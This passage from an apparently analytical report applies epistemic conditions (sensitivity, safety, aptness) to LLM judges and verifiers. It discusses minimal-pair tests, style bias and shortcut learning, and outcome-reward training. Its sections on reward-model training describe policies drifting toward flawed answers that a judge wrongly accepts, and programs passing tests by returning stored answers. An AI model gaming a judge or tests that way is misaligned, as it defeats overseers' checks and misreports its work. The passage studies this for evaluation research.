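Ernest Sosa's rubbish chute raises a different problem. In the version that Zhao discusses, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and concludes that it is now in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so it seems obvious that he knows where the bag is. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged. If we hold his method fixed, the sensitivity condition therefore rules out ordinary knowledge based on past experience. Under the other version of the condition, Ernie knows where the bag is, but the grandmother who can't see also counts as knowing, and Zhao concludes that neither version handles every case. Melchior (2021) found that some beliefs based on past experience are sensitive and others are not, a result too mixed to support a sensitivity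 theory of such knowledge.

Melchior solves this by requiring sensitivity for checking but not for knowing, so Ernie can know where the bag is even though he hasn't checked. The distinction suits judges well because developers use them to check answers. A judge that accepts an answer because the model that wrote it has an excellent record is in Ernie's position. Its acceptance may be well founded, but anyone who already has the record learns nothing more from the verdict.

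Piller (2017) argues in *Beware of Safety* that when we try to find something out, we want to be able to tell whether a belief is true, even if its truth would be bad news. He therefore treats sensitivity as an ability to distinguish situations, which comes in degrees and can fail through false acceptances or false rejections. How much of it we need depends on how harmful the mistakes would be. For a judge, this means measuring how often it can tell sound answers from flawed ones, and counting false acceptances and false rejections separately.

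### From the condition to a test

Researchers testing a judge can create the nearby situation that philosophers have to imagine. They make a minimal pair by copying an answer they know is correct and introducing one error, keeping the length, layout and tone the same. Using the same instructions for both, they record whether the judge accepts the correct answer and rejects the flawed one. To test adherence, they rewrite the correct answer in a different style without changing its content, and the judge should still accept it. Because a judge's output is partly random, each version needs several verdicts.

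Comparisons need more care, because the edit has to reverse which answer is better. In the advertisement example, A is already over the 100-character limit, so if the tester only lengthens B past it, a judge could still reasonably prefer B. The tester should also shorten A until it meets the limit.

Researchers used tests of this kind before language models became common as judges. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, a standard training set, they looked at examples where every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. The implication held in 2,158 of these examples and failed in 261, so a model could do well on them by looking for shared words.

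Their test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs of sentences in which this cue is always present, but the first sentence implies the second in only half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three other models were nearly always right when the implication held. When it didn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most categories, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' correct "yes" answers were mostly insensitive. The models did much better after training on examples like those in HANS, so their original training data were at least partly responsible for the errors.

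In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) collected many such failures and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In a toy example, they trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing it on more of them would not have revealed the problem. Moving the shapes showed that it had learned their positions.

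Vandenburgh describes a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the space above the patient's shoulders. The images of infected and healthy patients came from different collections, and this space differed between the two collections.

### Edits to the content

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied the idea to judges that decide whether a response satisfies a given criterion. For each conversation and criterion, one language model, Mistral-7B, wrote a response meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then assessed each response separately, with these results for 493 pairs:

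| Response meant to satisfy the criterion | Response meant to violate it | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | Judge rejects | 186 | 37.7% |
| Judge accepts | Judge accepts | 107 | 21.7% |
| Judge rejects | Judge rejects | 112 | 22.7% |
| Judge rejects | Judge accepts | 88 | 17.8% |

The judge classified about 60% of individual responses correctly, but it got both responses right in only 37.7% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from coin tosses. It accepted 293 of the responses that were meant to satisfy the criterion, and for 107 of them (37%) it also accepted the counterpart that was meant to violate it. Its acceptances of those 107 responses match the intended labels but fail the sensitivity test.

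Melchior doesn't count a method as a check if it answers at random, always gives the same answer, or is always wrong. This judge doesn't fit entirely into any of these categories, but it gave the same answer to both responses in 44% of pairs and got both wrong in another 18%. The pairs weren't strictly minimal, since the model wrote the two responses separately and they could differ in many ways. The judge is also small and no longer recent, so these rates provide little evidence about the best judges of 2026. More generally, accuracy on separate responses can hide how seldom a judge tells the two members of a pair apart. This judge was right about 60% of separate responses but got both members right in only 37.7% of pairs.

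*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) introduced increasing levels of factual error into answers to questions from Google searches, and gave the judge a reference answer to compare them with. With Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, as judge, the correlation between the level of error and the score was −0.63 by Pearson's measure and −0.79 by Kendall's, which considers only the order. On both measures, −1 would mean a perfect match between more errors and lower scores. The scores usually fell as errors increased, though methods that used a language model as judge generally did worse than the other techniques in the study. A judge could have a strong correlation over the whole range and still miss a single error, which may be all that separates a valid proof from an invalid one.

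*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides tests for both of Nozick's conditions. Some reverse the meaning of a response, which should change the judge's verdict. Others change its layout, wording or length but keep the meaning, which should not change the score. But reversing the meaning is a drastic edit, and a judge that notices it may still miss a smaller error, such as a wrong sign.

### Edits to the style

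The benchmark RM-Bench varies content and style together. According to *RightDiff* (2026), RM-Bench targets reward models that miss subtle differences in content and those that are swayed by style. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct or preferred responses and three rejected ones. Each set includes a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting.

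RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2024) pairs each good response with each bad one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the styles match. In three "easy" ones the better response has the more elaborate style, and in three "hard" ones it has the plainer style. A judge that always picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would get all the easy comparisons right, none of the hard ones, and half of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, but the separate scores would reveal its preference for elaborate style. Liu and colleagues reported that leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% when style favoured the wrong response, slightly worse than guessing.

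Another benchmark, reWordBench, changes the form of a text but keeps its meaning. One of its edits converts the text to speech and back. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes large drops in reward models' accuracy even after minor edits. These are failures of adherence, since the better answer is still better but the model no longer scores it higher. However, an edit like the speech conversion could garble a formula or a line of code, in which case a lower score may be correct.

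The makers of such tests therefore have to check their edits. *DynaCF* (2026) automatically edits surface cues in the preferred answer to measure how far a reward model relies on them. It keeps an edited answer only if at least 55% of the tokens overlap with the original (75% for code) and all the numbers in mathematics and code survive. If no edit passes, the method assumes no reliance on shortcuts for that example. These checks exclude badly damaged copies but can't guarantee that the meaning is the same, because adding "not" to a long answer can make it false while leaving almost every token in place.

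Research on grammar suggests that having a language model check the edits would distort the test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be grammatical and the other not. It used 348 English pairs, each rated by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. Selecting pairs with a language model made the benchmark easier for language models. The models that select the pairs can share preferences with the models being tested, so they tend to discard the pairs those models would fail.

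The same could happen with tests of judges. If a language model is used to check which inserted errors are real, it may discard the subtle ones that judges also miss, which would make the judges look more sensitive than they are. Where possible, it is better to insert errors that a program can confirm, such as a bug that makes a unit test fail or a false step that a formal proof checker rejects. For other kinds of answer, people have to check the pairs.

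## Whether the verdict could easily have been wrong

A judge can reject the flawed member of a minimal pair and still be a poor guide to other answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar case from Alvin Goldman. Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly, at 38°C. In the most similar situation in which her temperature was different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it. She would not have held her belief if it had been false, so it meets Nozick's condition. But she could easily have read the thermometer when it was wrong, and she would have believed the incorrect reading.

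Philosophers exclude such cases with a condition called safety. A true belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong, given the way she formed it. We can apply this to a judge by checking whether the same method leads it to any false verdicts in similar cases. Ernest Sosa introduced the term in 1999, and Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson have their own versions. The differences between these versions affect what we should conclude about a judge.

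### Three versions of safety

Sosa's condition uses the same boxed arrow as Nozick's:

B(p) □→ p.

Sosa's condition is that if the person believed p, p would be true. On the usual way of evaluating such conditionals, every true belief would meet this condition, because the world most like ours is our own, and p is true there. Sosa therefore requires p to be true in all close worlds in which the person believes it on the same basis. If someone looks at noon at a clock that has stopped at twelve, her belief that it is noon is true but fails this requirement, because she could easily have looked a minute earlier and falsely believed it was noon.

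This version considers only beliefs in the same proposition, so it can count a lucky mathematical belief as safe. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses Pritchard's example of Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that gives random answers. It happens to show the correct answer, 156. Because 12 × 13 is necessarily 156, Mathema could not have believed this falsely, and his belief counts as safe even though he could just as easily have believed that the answer was 157.

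Pritchard's version handles this case because it includes whatever the person would have believed on the same basis. It also tolerates some errors, since the belief must be true in all the closest worlds but only in most of the others nearby. Fett (2018), in *Do Safety Failures Preclude Knowledge?*, explains why Pritchard needs both standards. In the rubbish-chute case, Ernie seems to know where his bag is, although a loose piece of tin or a stray cat could have stopped it. This suggests that a person can have knowledge despite errors in a few nearby worlds. But someone who knows only the odds doesn't seem to know that her lottery ticket lost, even though it loses in nearly all nearby worlds. Fett objects that Pritchard has joined two principles that differ on how secure knowledge must be.

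Williamson allows no errors in close cases, and he counts more cases as close. For a person to know p, any similar proposition she believes on a similar basis must be true in every close case. Some of his formulations include every belief she forms by the same method. Suppose Pat believes whatever she reads on cards drawn from a hat. The first card states that oranges are fruits, and the next that America is a province of Australia. Her belief about oranges is unsafe because the same method led her to a false belief about America. But Williamson doesn't offer safety as an independent test of knowledge, because he thinks which cases count as similar depends partly on whether we would call the original case knowledge.

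Consider a verifier that rejects every proof, and suppose it has just rejected one with an error in line nine. That text could not have been a valid proof, just as 12 × 13 could not have been 157. The three versions give different results:

| Version | Verdicts that count | False verdicts allowed | Is the rejection safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa | Those on the same proof | None in close cases | Yes, trivially |
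| Pritchard | All those on the same basis | None in the closest cases, a few in others nearby | No, if a valid proof is among the closest cases or valid proofs are common nearby |
| Williamson | Those on similar proofs, on the same or a similar basis | None in close cases | No, if any close case is a valid proof |

Sosa's version gives a less trivial result if the proposition concerns whatever proof the author submitted. But if the author could not easily have submitted a valid proof, the rejection is again safe, although the verifier has read nothing. Even the other two versions count such a rejection as safe if every proof that could easily have reached the verifier is flawed.

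### Why safety is not sensitivity

Sosa's safety condition looks like the contrapositive of Nozick's sensitivity condition. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B then not A". If this were also true of statements about what would have happened, safety and sensitivity would be the same condition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two with a counterexample from David Lewis. Olga goes to a party, and Boris stays away because she is there. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away, because he would then have come.

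Testing a judge for sensitivity means making the answer wrong and checking whether the verdict changes, while testing it for safety means checking whether the answer is right in the cases where it gives that verdict. A verifier that accepts every program it receives isn't sensitive. But if it receives only programs that have passed a good test suite, its acceptances are still safe, because faulty programs rarely reach it.

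Testers can't observe close worlds, but they can count verdicts. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of valid proofs and 20% of flawed ones. The 20% measures how often it fails to notice a flaw, and it stays the same in any batch with the same kinds of flaws. The share of its acceptances that are correct is closer to what safety requires, and this depends heavily on the batch:

| Valid proofs in a batch of 1,000 | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Share of acceptances that are correct |
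|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 931 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 475 | 100 | 82.6% |
| 100 | 95 | 180 | 34.5% |

Williamson (2009) would not accept such a share as a measure of safety. He argues in *Probability and Danger* that safety has the structure of possibility, not of probability. If someone is safe from being shot by X, by Y and by anyone else, she is safe from being shot. This inference fails if "safe" only means that the risk is small, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

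The same problem arises with long proofs. A verifier with a 99.5% chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others, has only a 37% chance of judging a 200-step proof correctly at every step. The problem would disappear if the verifier had no chance of error at any step, but nobody can show that this is true of a language model that picks its words partly at random. Vandenburgh suggests the more practical approach of counting a possibility as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold.

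### The generality problem

All three versions depend on how the person's method is described, and different descriptions can give opposite results. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The eight judgments on the advertisements in the first part of this report illustrate it. Judgment 1 counted the characters and correctly chose B. If its method was "run this model with this prompt", three of the eight runs were wrong, so the verdict was unsafe. If its method was "count the characters and let the limit decide", only Judgments 1 to 3 used it and all three were right, so the verdict looks safe. If the description includes the full text of the judgment, there is no other case to compare it with, so any correct verdict is trivially safe.

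Ignoring the method used to reach a verdict doesn't help either. In *Luck and normative achievements*, Guindon imagines someone who correctly guesses that Anna is a Libra. Normally he would have asked her, and she would have told him the truth, so he could not easily have been wrong about her sign. His guess counts as unsafe only if we compare it with other cases in which he guesses.

Williamson draws fine distinctions between methods. Inferring from a wedding ring that a woman is married is one method if she reliably wears her ring, and another if she doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why he needs such distinctions. Someone who sees a pencil on the desk in front of her knows that it is there, but if she backs far enough away, it becomes a blur and her beliefs about it become guesses. If looking from nearby and looking from far away were the same method, the later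 guesses would make her first belief unsafe. There is a similar reason to treat verdicts on one-page proofs separately from verdicts on fifty-page proofs.

But if we can always describe the method more finely, we can make any correct verdict safe. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving Safety from Counterexamples*, argues that a method can include external conditions, such as the conditions of observation, but that we can't pick arbitrary parts of the environment and hold them fixed. Suppose a clock works for one minute a day and someone happens to look at it during that minute. She meant to rely on a clock that works all day, so her method isn't "reading a clock during the minute it works".

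Grundmann's appeal to what the person meant to rely on is helpful for judges, because developers can specify before testing which model, prompt and sampling procedure they mean to rely on, and for what kind of answer. Discarding every judgment that contains no character count is part of the method if they plan it in advance. If they think of it only after seeing the errors, they need to test the new method on new cases.

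Whether a verdict could easily have been wrong also depends on which other verdicts count. In an example that Zhao takes from the literature, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar about a match and learns that it ended in a tie. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about the score. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie, even though the customer could easily have given her a false belief about the score instead. A verifier may likewise be reliable about whether a proof is flawed but often wrong about which line contains the flaw. Its mistakes about lines do not make its rejections unsafe if the question was only whether to accept the proof, but they do matter if someone will use its comments to repair the proof.

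Zhao argues that no general rule about which propositions count towards a belief's safety can handle every case. In his main example, Roger's friend lies to him about a secret programme, but the friend is himself mistaken, so Roger ends up believing the truth. The truth could not easily have been otherwise, and the friend is reliable on every other question. Roger's belief is therefore safe unless we also count what he would believe about his friend's opinions. But Zhao argues that counting those beliefs would also make us deny some cases of genuine knowledge. This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but a much smaller one for testing a judge, because someone can decide in advance which question the judge has to answer.

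### Reliable classifiers and irrelevant features

Vandenburgh uses safety to explain why we may be unable to trust an accurate classifier. He argues that to accept a model's output without further checking, and to act on it, we have to be in a position to know that it is correct. The Blue Bus case suggests that a model can be right nearly all the time without putting us in that position, so he rejects the view that reliability in use is enough.

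His main example is the Covid-19 detector that relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders. In the 2021 study he describes, DeGrave and colleagues made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and the model performed worse on them. Some of its correct diagnoses were therefore unsafe, because it could have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient whose X-ray had a similar background. A test set from the same two collections would not have revealed this.

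Vandenburgh warns against judging how close two situations are by how much their data files differ. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to one side, though that may change almost every pixel of the X-ray. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The two files would be identical, but such a swap is remote from normal hospital practice. Similarly, renaming the variables in a proof changes nearly every line without changing the argument.

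He also shows that a model can use an irrelevant feature safely. Suppose a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1. The model computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. For a judge, x could stand for whether a proof is valid and y for whether its layout is neat:

| Valid (x) | Neat (y) | z | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
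| 0 | 0 | 0 | Reject | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Reject | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Accept | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | Accept | Yes |

Neatness never changes a verdict, and no verdict is unsafe. A tool that estimates which features influenced the output would still reasonably list neatness, because it raises z for a valid proof. With the formula x + 0.6y, the model would also accept a flawed proof with a neat layout, since z would be 0.6, and its acceptance of a valid, neat proof would then be unsafe. Finding that a judge's internal computation responds to formatting is therefore a reason to investigate further, but showing that its verdicts are unsafe requires a case in which the formatting leads to a false verdict.

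### When the cases change

Safety also depends on where someone uses the judge. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. The detector's diagnoses are safe where SARS is very rare. If a hospital with many SARS patients adopts the same model and method, all the resulting Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because each patient could easily have been someone with SARS.

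The fake barn example, which Goldman made famous, has the same structure. Henry is driving through a district full of painted barn fronts. He has good eyesight and is looking at the only real barn, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn.

The intuition that Henry lacks knowledge is less solid than its fame suggests. Guindon points out that the usual argument is circular, because philosophers use safety to explain why Henry lacks knowledge and then use his case as evidence for safety. He also reports that people's judgments vary with the details of the story, and that older people are less likely than younger ones to say that Henry knows. Grundmann cites a survey by Horvath and Wiegmann in which most expert epistemologists did not share the textbook view.

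*In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (Kelp, 2011) gives a version with more practical consequences. Gina, a diamond expert, has a handful of fakes made by a secret new technique that her tests can't detect, with one real diamond among them. She picks the real one by chance, tests it and concludes that it is real. Kelp argues that she is not entitled to tell a buyer so. Whether or not Gina counts as knowing, a buyer who relied on her tests for the whole handful would mostly buy fakes. Similarly, if most programs in a batch pass their unit tests by returning stored answers, a developer who relies on those tests will mostly accept such programs.

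Vandenburgh concludes that clever attacks on a model matter only if they are likely enough where the model is used, just as fakes matter only where they are common. Researchers can make image classifiers fail by changing a single pixel, but people can also be fooled, for example by mules painted as zebras, and visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. Keeping adversaries away from a model's inputs can therefore work as well as making the model robust. In a footnote, he makes an exception for inputs that nobody can secure and adversaries who are sophisticated, such as people who design social media bots to avoid detection.

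A judge that supplies the reward for another model falls under this exception. Training also reinforces flawed answers that the judge happens to accept, even if the policy model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose the policy writes a sound proof in 30% of its attempts and a flawed proof that the judge accepts in 0.01%. If the judge also accepts every sound proof and rejects all other attempts, nearly all its acceptances are correct. But the accepted flawed proofs earn the same reward as the sound ones. If training makes the two equally common, half the acceptances will be false, even though the judge hasn't changed.

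The developer can't keep the policy from influencing the judge's inputs, because the judge has to read the policy's answers. A penalty for moving far from the reference version may slow the policy's drift towards flawed answers, but those answers still earn the reward. Vandenburgh's principle is right, and the standard it sets depends heavily on how the judge is used. A judge that ranks a fixed set of student essays, written before anyone knew about the judge, doesn't need to withstand every possible trick. But a judge used in training has to withstand whatever tricks training is likely to find, and test results from before training are weak evidence that it will.

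### Safety from error on a question

Piller thinks epistemologists have been concerned with the wrong kind of safety. He distinguishes holding a safe belief from being safe from error on a question. Someone who looks at his watch on his wedding day and believes he will be late wants to be right about the time, but he doesn't want this belief to be true, either now or in similar situations.

A belief can also be safe even though the person is bad at answering the question. Piller describes a brother who is always right when he believes someone has insulted him, because he notices only insults shouted in his face. His beliefs that he has been insulted are safe. But he misses every subtle insult, so he isn't safe from error about whether people are insulting him. Piller concludes that being safe from error is a form of sensitivity, since it requires the ability to tell insults from other remarks.

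A verifier that rejects only proofs with glaring errors is like the brother. Its rejections are safe, but it accepts many flawed proofs. Changing Vandenburgh's formula to 0.4x + 0.3xy produces the opposite failing. The model then accepts only proofs that are both valid and neat, so its acceptances are always correct, but it rejects every valid proof with an untidy layout. In both cases, one of the two verdicts is safe, but the judge could still easily be wrong about whether a proof is valid.

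Piller's objection applies most clearly to Sosa's version, which concerns a single proposition. Pritchard's version comes closer to what Piller wants, because it can count a false acceptance against a correct rejection if both came from the same method.

But Piller goes too far when he denies safe beliefs any place in the theory of knowledge, at least if the argument extends to judges. Someone deciding whether to rely on an acceptance needs to know how often such acceptances are correct. The verifier in the earlier table could tell valid proofs from flawed ones equally well in all three batches, yet its acceptances were almost always right in one batch and usually wrong in another. Piller himself notes that a test for a very rare condition is useful only if false positives are rarer than the condition.

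### Good verdicts that could easily have been wrong

Other critics argue that people can know things even when they could easily have been wrong. Fett discusses an example by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh. Someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. If that person had lost, she would have put a tasteless toxin in the glass, and the drinker would have believed falsely that the water was pure. The belief is therefore unsafe, but nobody touched the water, and Fett thinks the drinker knows it is pure. In the stopped-clock case, by contrast, something has actually gone wrong with the evidence.

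Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, describes a similar case by Juan Comesaña. Judy tells John correctly that a party will be at Andy's house. Andy doesn't want John there and has asked Judy to warn him if she invites John, so he can move the party. But John introduced himself to Judy as Jack, so she gave no warning and Andy didn't move the party. John seems to know where the party is, although he would have been wrong if he had given his real name.

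Pritchard denies that the drinker knows the water is pure, because her belief could easily have been false. He thinks the example misleads us because she has used her abilities well. Grundmann defends safety against both examples by allowing external conditions to be part of a method. If changing those conditions changes the method, an error under the changed conditions need not make the original belief unsafe. This can let the beliefs in some such cases count as knowledge, but it requires a principled way to decide which conditions belong to the method.

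Suppose a verifier runs a good set of tests on a program and correctly accepts it. That morning, an engineer almost installed an update that would have made every test report a pass. The verdict could easily have been wrong, but it wasn't luckily correct in the sense used here, because the verifier based it on tests that worked. The near miss is a reason to improve how the team installs updates, but it isn't evidence that the verifier checked badly.

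### Safe verdicts without competence

Pritchard himself found a case showing that safety isn't enough for knowledge. Temp records the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken, and its readings vary at random. But whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true and could not easily have been false, so they are safe. Yet he doesn't know the temperature, because he is reading a broken thermometer and the helper is making the room match it.

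A verifier can be in Temp's position if its test labels come from its own verdicts. Each verdict then matches its label whatever the verifier concluded, so its perfect score is no evidence that it can judge proofs.

The problem can also arise without a helper. In the blog post *Epistemic Luck*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) imagines a nineteenth-century astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict that two asteroids won't collide. The prediction is right, but the calculated paths are wrong, and the real reason for the miss lies in general relativity. If the asteroids would also have missed each other in every similar situation, the astronomer's belief is safe, but it still seems lucky. The verifier that rejects a proof because it misreads line three is in much the same position if the proof's author always makes a real error somewhere else.

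In these cases the belief is true, but not because the person was good at finding the truth. Sosa later made this idea central to his theory. He compares beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Temp's beliefs aren't apt, since the helper makes them true.

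A verdict is apt if it is correct because the judge checked the relevant property competently. Aptness is therefore close to groundedness. The verifier that misread line three did not reach an apt verdict, even if every proof it ever receives is flawed. A verdict can be apt without being safe, that is, even if it could easily have been wrong. Sosa holds that an archer's shot is still apt if her skill or the conditions could easily have been worse and made her miss. Likewise, the acceptance based on working tests is apt, even though the update almost disabled them.

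Aptness has the opposite weakness when the surroundings are full of fakes. Kelp describes Pritchard's example of a range where hidden force fields repel arrows from every target except the one the archer hits. The shot is apt, although it would have failed at any other target. Sosa accepts that Henry's belief about the barn is also apt, and counts it as "animal knowledge". He attributes our doubts to Henry's lack of "reflective knowledge", which would require an apt belief that his first belief is apt. Kelp replies that Henry and Gina haven't fully exercised the relevant competence, because recognising a real barn or diamond involves telling it apart from other things in its surroundings.

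Pritchard's solution is to require both safety and success through ability. For a judge, this means a correct verdict should come from a competent check, and the same check should rarely fail on the other answers the judge is likely to be given. Accuracy on a fixed test set can't establish either. A tester has to find out what the verdict depended on, for example by editing the answer, and also sample the answers that the judge will be given in use.

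## Whether verdict rewards favour grounded judging

Wang and colleagues, who trained judges with the help of human critiques, argue that outcome rewards suit mathematics much better than judging, because a judge that chooses between two responses can easily guess right. We can put the worry as an argument:

1. The reward depends only on the verdict.
2. With two possible verdicts, ungrounded routes often lead to the correct one.
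3. Ungrounded routes are easier to learn than real checking.
4. Therefore, training on verdicts need not produce grounded judging.

The conclusion is only that training can fail. How often it fails depends on how well the ungrounded routes work and how much easier they are to learn than grounded judging.

### The premises

The first premise is true by definition, but over many comparisons careful judgments may earn the reward more often than guesses. On an exam marked only on final answers, for example, students who know the method still outscore those who guess, as long as the answers are hard to guess.

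Wang and colleagues tested the second premise by comparing the two kinds of task. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. When models compared two responses, correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human expert's, so some of these verdicts may have had a good basis that the expert didn't mention.

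The contrast with mathematics is also less sharp than this suggests. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model look for invalid steps in solutions that reached the correct answer to another set of mathematics problems. It found at least one in 20 to 40% of the solutions, depending on which model wrote them. Blind guessing is hopeless when answers are open-ended, but a model can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Ding and colleagues add that a model can often guess the label when asked only whether a solution contains an error, which is a verifier's task.

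Having two options doesn't fix the success rate of bad reasoning at one half. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that unsound reasoning picks the correct option as

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model's flawed reasoning favours the correct option anyway. Suppose n is 2 and λ is 0.4. If the wrong option is obviously bad, s might be 0.95, and β is then 0.77. If the wrong option is tempting, s might be 0.3, and β is 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

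Guo and colleagues trained two models on two-option questions, choosing the wrong option by how often the model itself had fallen for it. They then tested the models on questions with ten options:

| Wrong option in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Least tempting | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Most tempting | 53.2% | 47.0% |

The most tempting options were barely better than random ones, but the least tempting ones did real harm. With those, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, and their outputs became shorter. For judges, this suggests that the second premise is mainly a problem with easy pairs. Almost any route to the verdict is rewarded when one response is good and the other is obviously bad, but shallow judging is penalised when the bad response looks good.

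Some good evidence supports the third premise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes arithmetic experiments in which a checker wrongly rewarded outputs containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing the word was easier than doing the arithmetic. When it was "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) attributes such differences mainly to how often the model initially shows the rewarded behaviour and how well that behaviour correlates with correct answers. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* already favoured longer responses, so training could easily strengthen that preference.

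But where no cue predicts the answer, a model's only easy route is guessing, and it can't get better at guessing. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model sees the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain containing that point. There are two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer with a slight initial tendency to move forward learns from outcome rewards alone to follow the chain link by link, provided enough training examples start near the end of a chain. Without any such examples, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

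The same researchers found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. It solved 52.9% of hard problems after training only on hard problems, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties. So a model can learn a sound method even when only two answers are possible or when the reward ignores its reasoning.

### The theorem of Wen and colleagues

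The strongest reply to the worry comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They consider a model that writes out its reasoning before an answer and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Reasoning counts as sound if it is logically accurate and complete. For a given question, let

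- p be the share of outputs with sound reasoning,
- α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer,
- β be the chance that unsound reasoning does, and
- σ be the standard deviation of the reward.

The mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

Outputs with sound reasoning have an average reward of α, so they exceed the mean by

α − μ = (1 − p)α − (1 − p)β = (1 − p)(α − β).

In the same way, outputs with unsound reasoning differ from the mean by β − μ = −p(α − β). GRPO divides these differences by σ, which gives the expected advantages:

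sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

Whenever α exceeds β, the first is positive and the second is negative for any p between 0 and 1. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward doesn't directly depend on it.

Wen and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that α exceeds β, which they expect because pretraining has given language models a good grasp of logic. They accept that this can fail when a model's biases happen to produce correct answers. The second is that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and that its rewards are not all the same. The proof also uses a simplified update, without the usual limits on how far the model can change in one step. It also assumes that reinforcing the sampled outputs makes sound reasoning more likely in general, which depends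 on how the network generalises.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same condition by treating the reward as a checker that makes mistakes. In their terms, α is the rate at which the checker accepts good outputs and β the rate at which it accepts bad ones. They derive an equation for how the share of good outputs changes over time:

dp/dt = η × (α − β)/σ × p²(1 − p)²,

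where η sets the speed of learning. The share grows if α − β is positive, drifts if it is zero and shrinks if it is negative. When they trained a small model to write Python programs and corrupted its rewards by varying amounts, its accuracy rose or fell as the equation predicts.

To see whether outcome rewards improve reasoning in practice, Wen and colleagues needed a measure that excludes lucky answers. The usual one, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the correct answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its chain of thought, meaning its written reasoning, is also correct. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, then

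CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose four of eight attempts have the correct answer but only one of those has correct reasoning. Pass@2 is then 79%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

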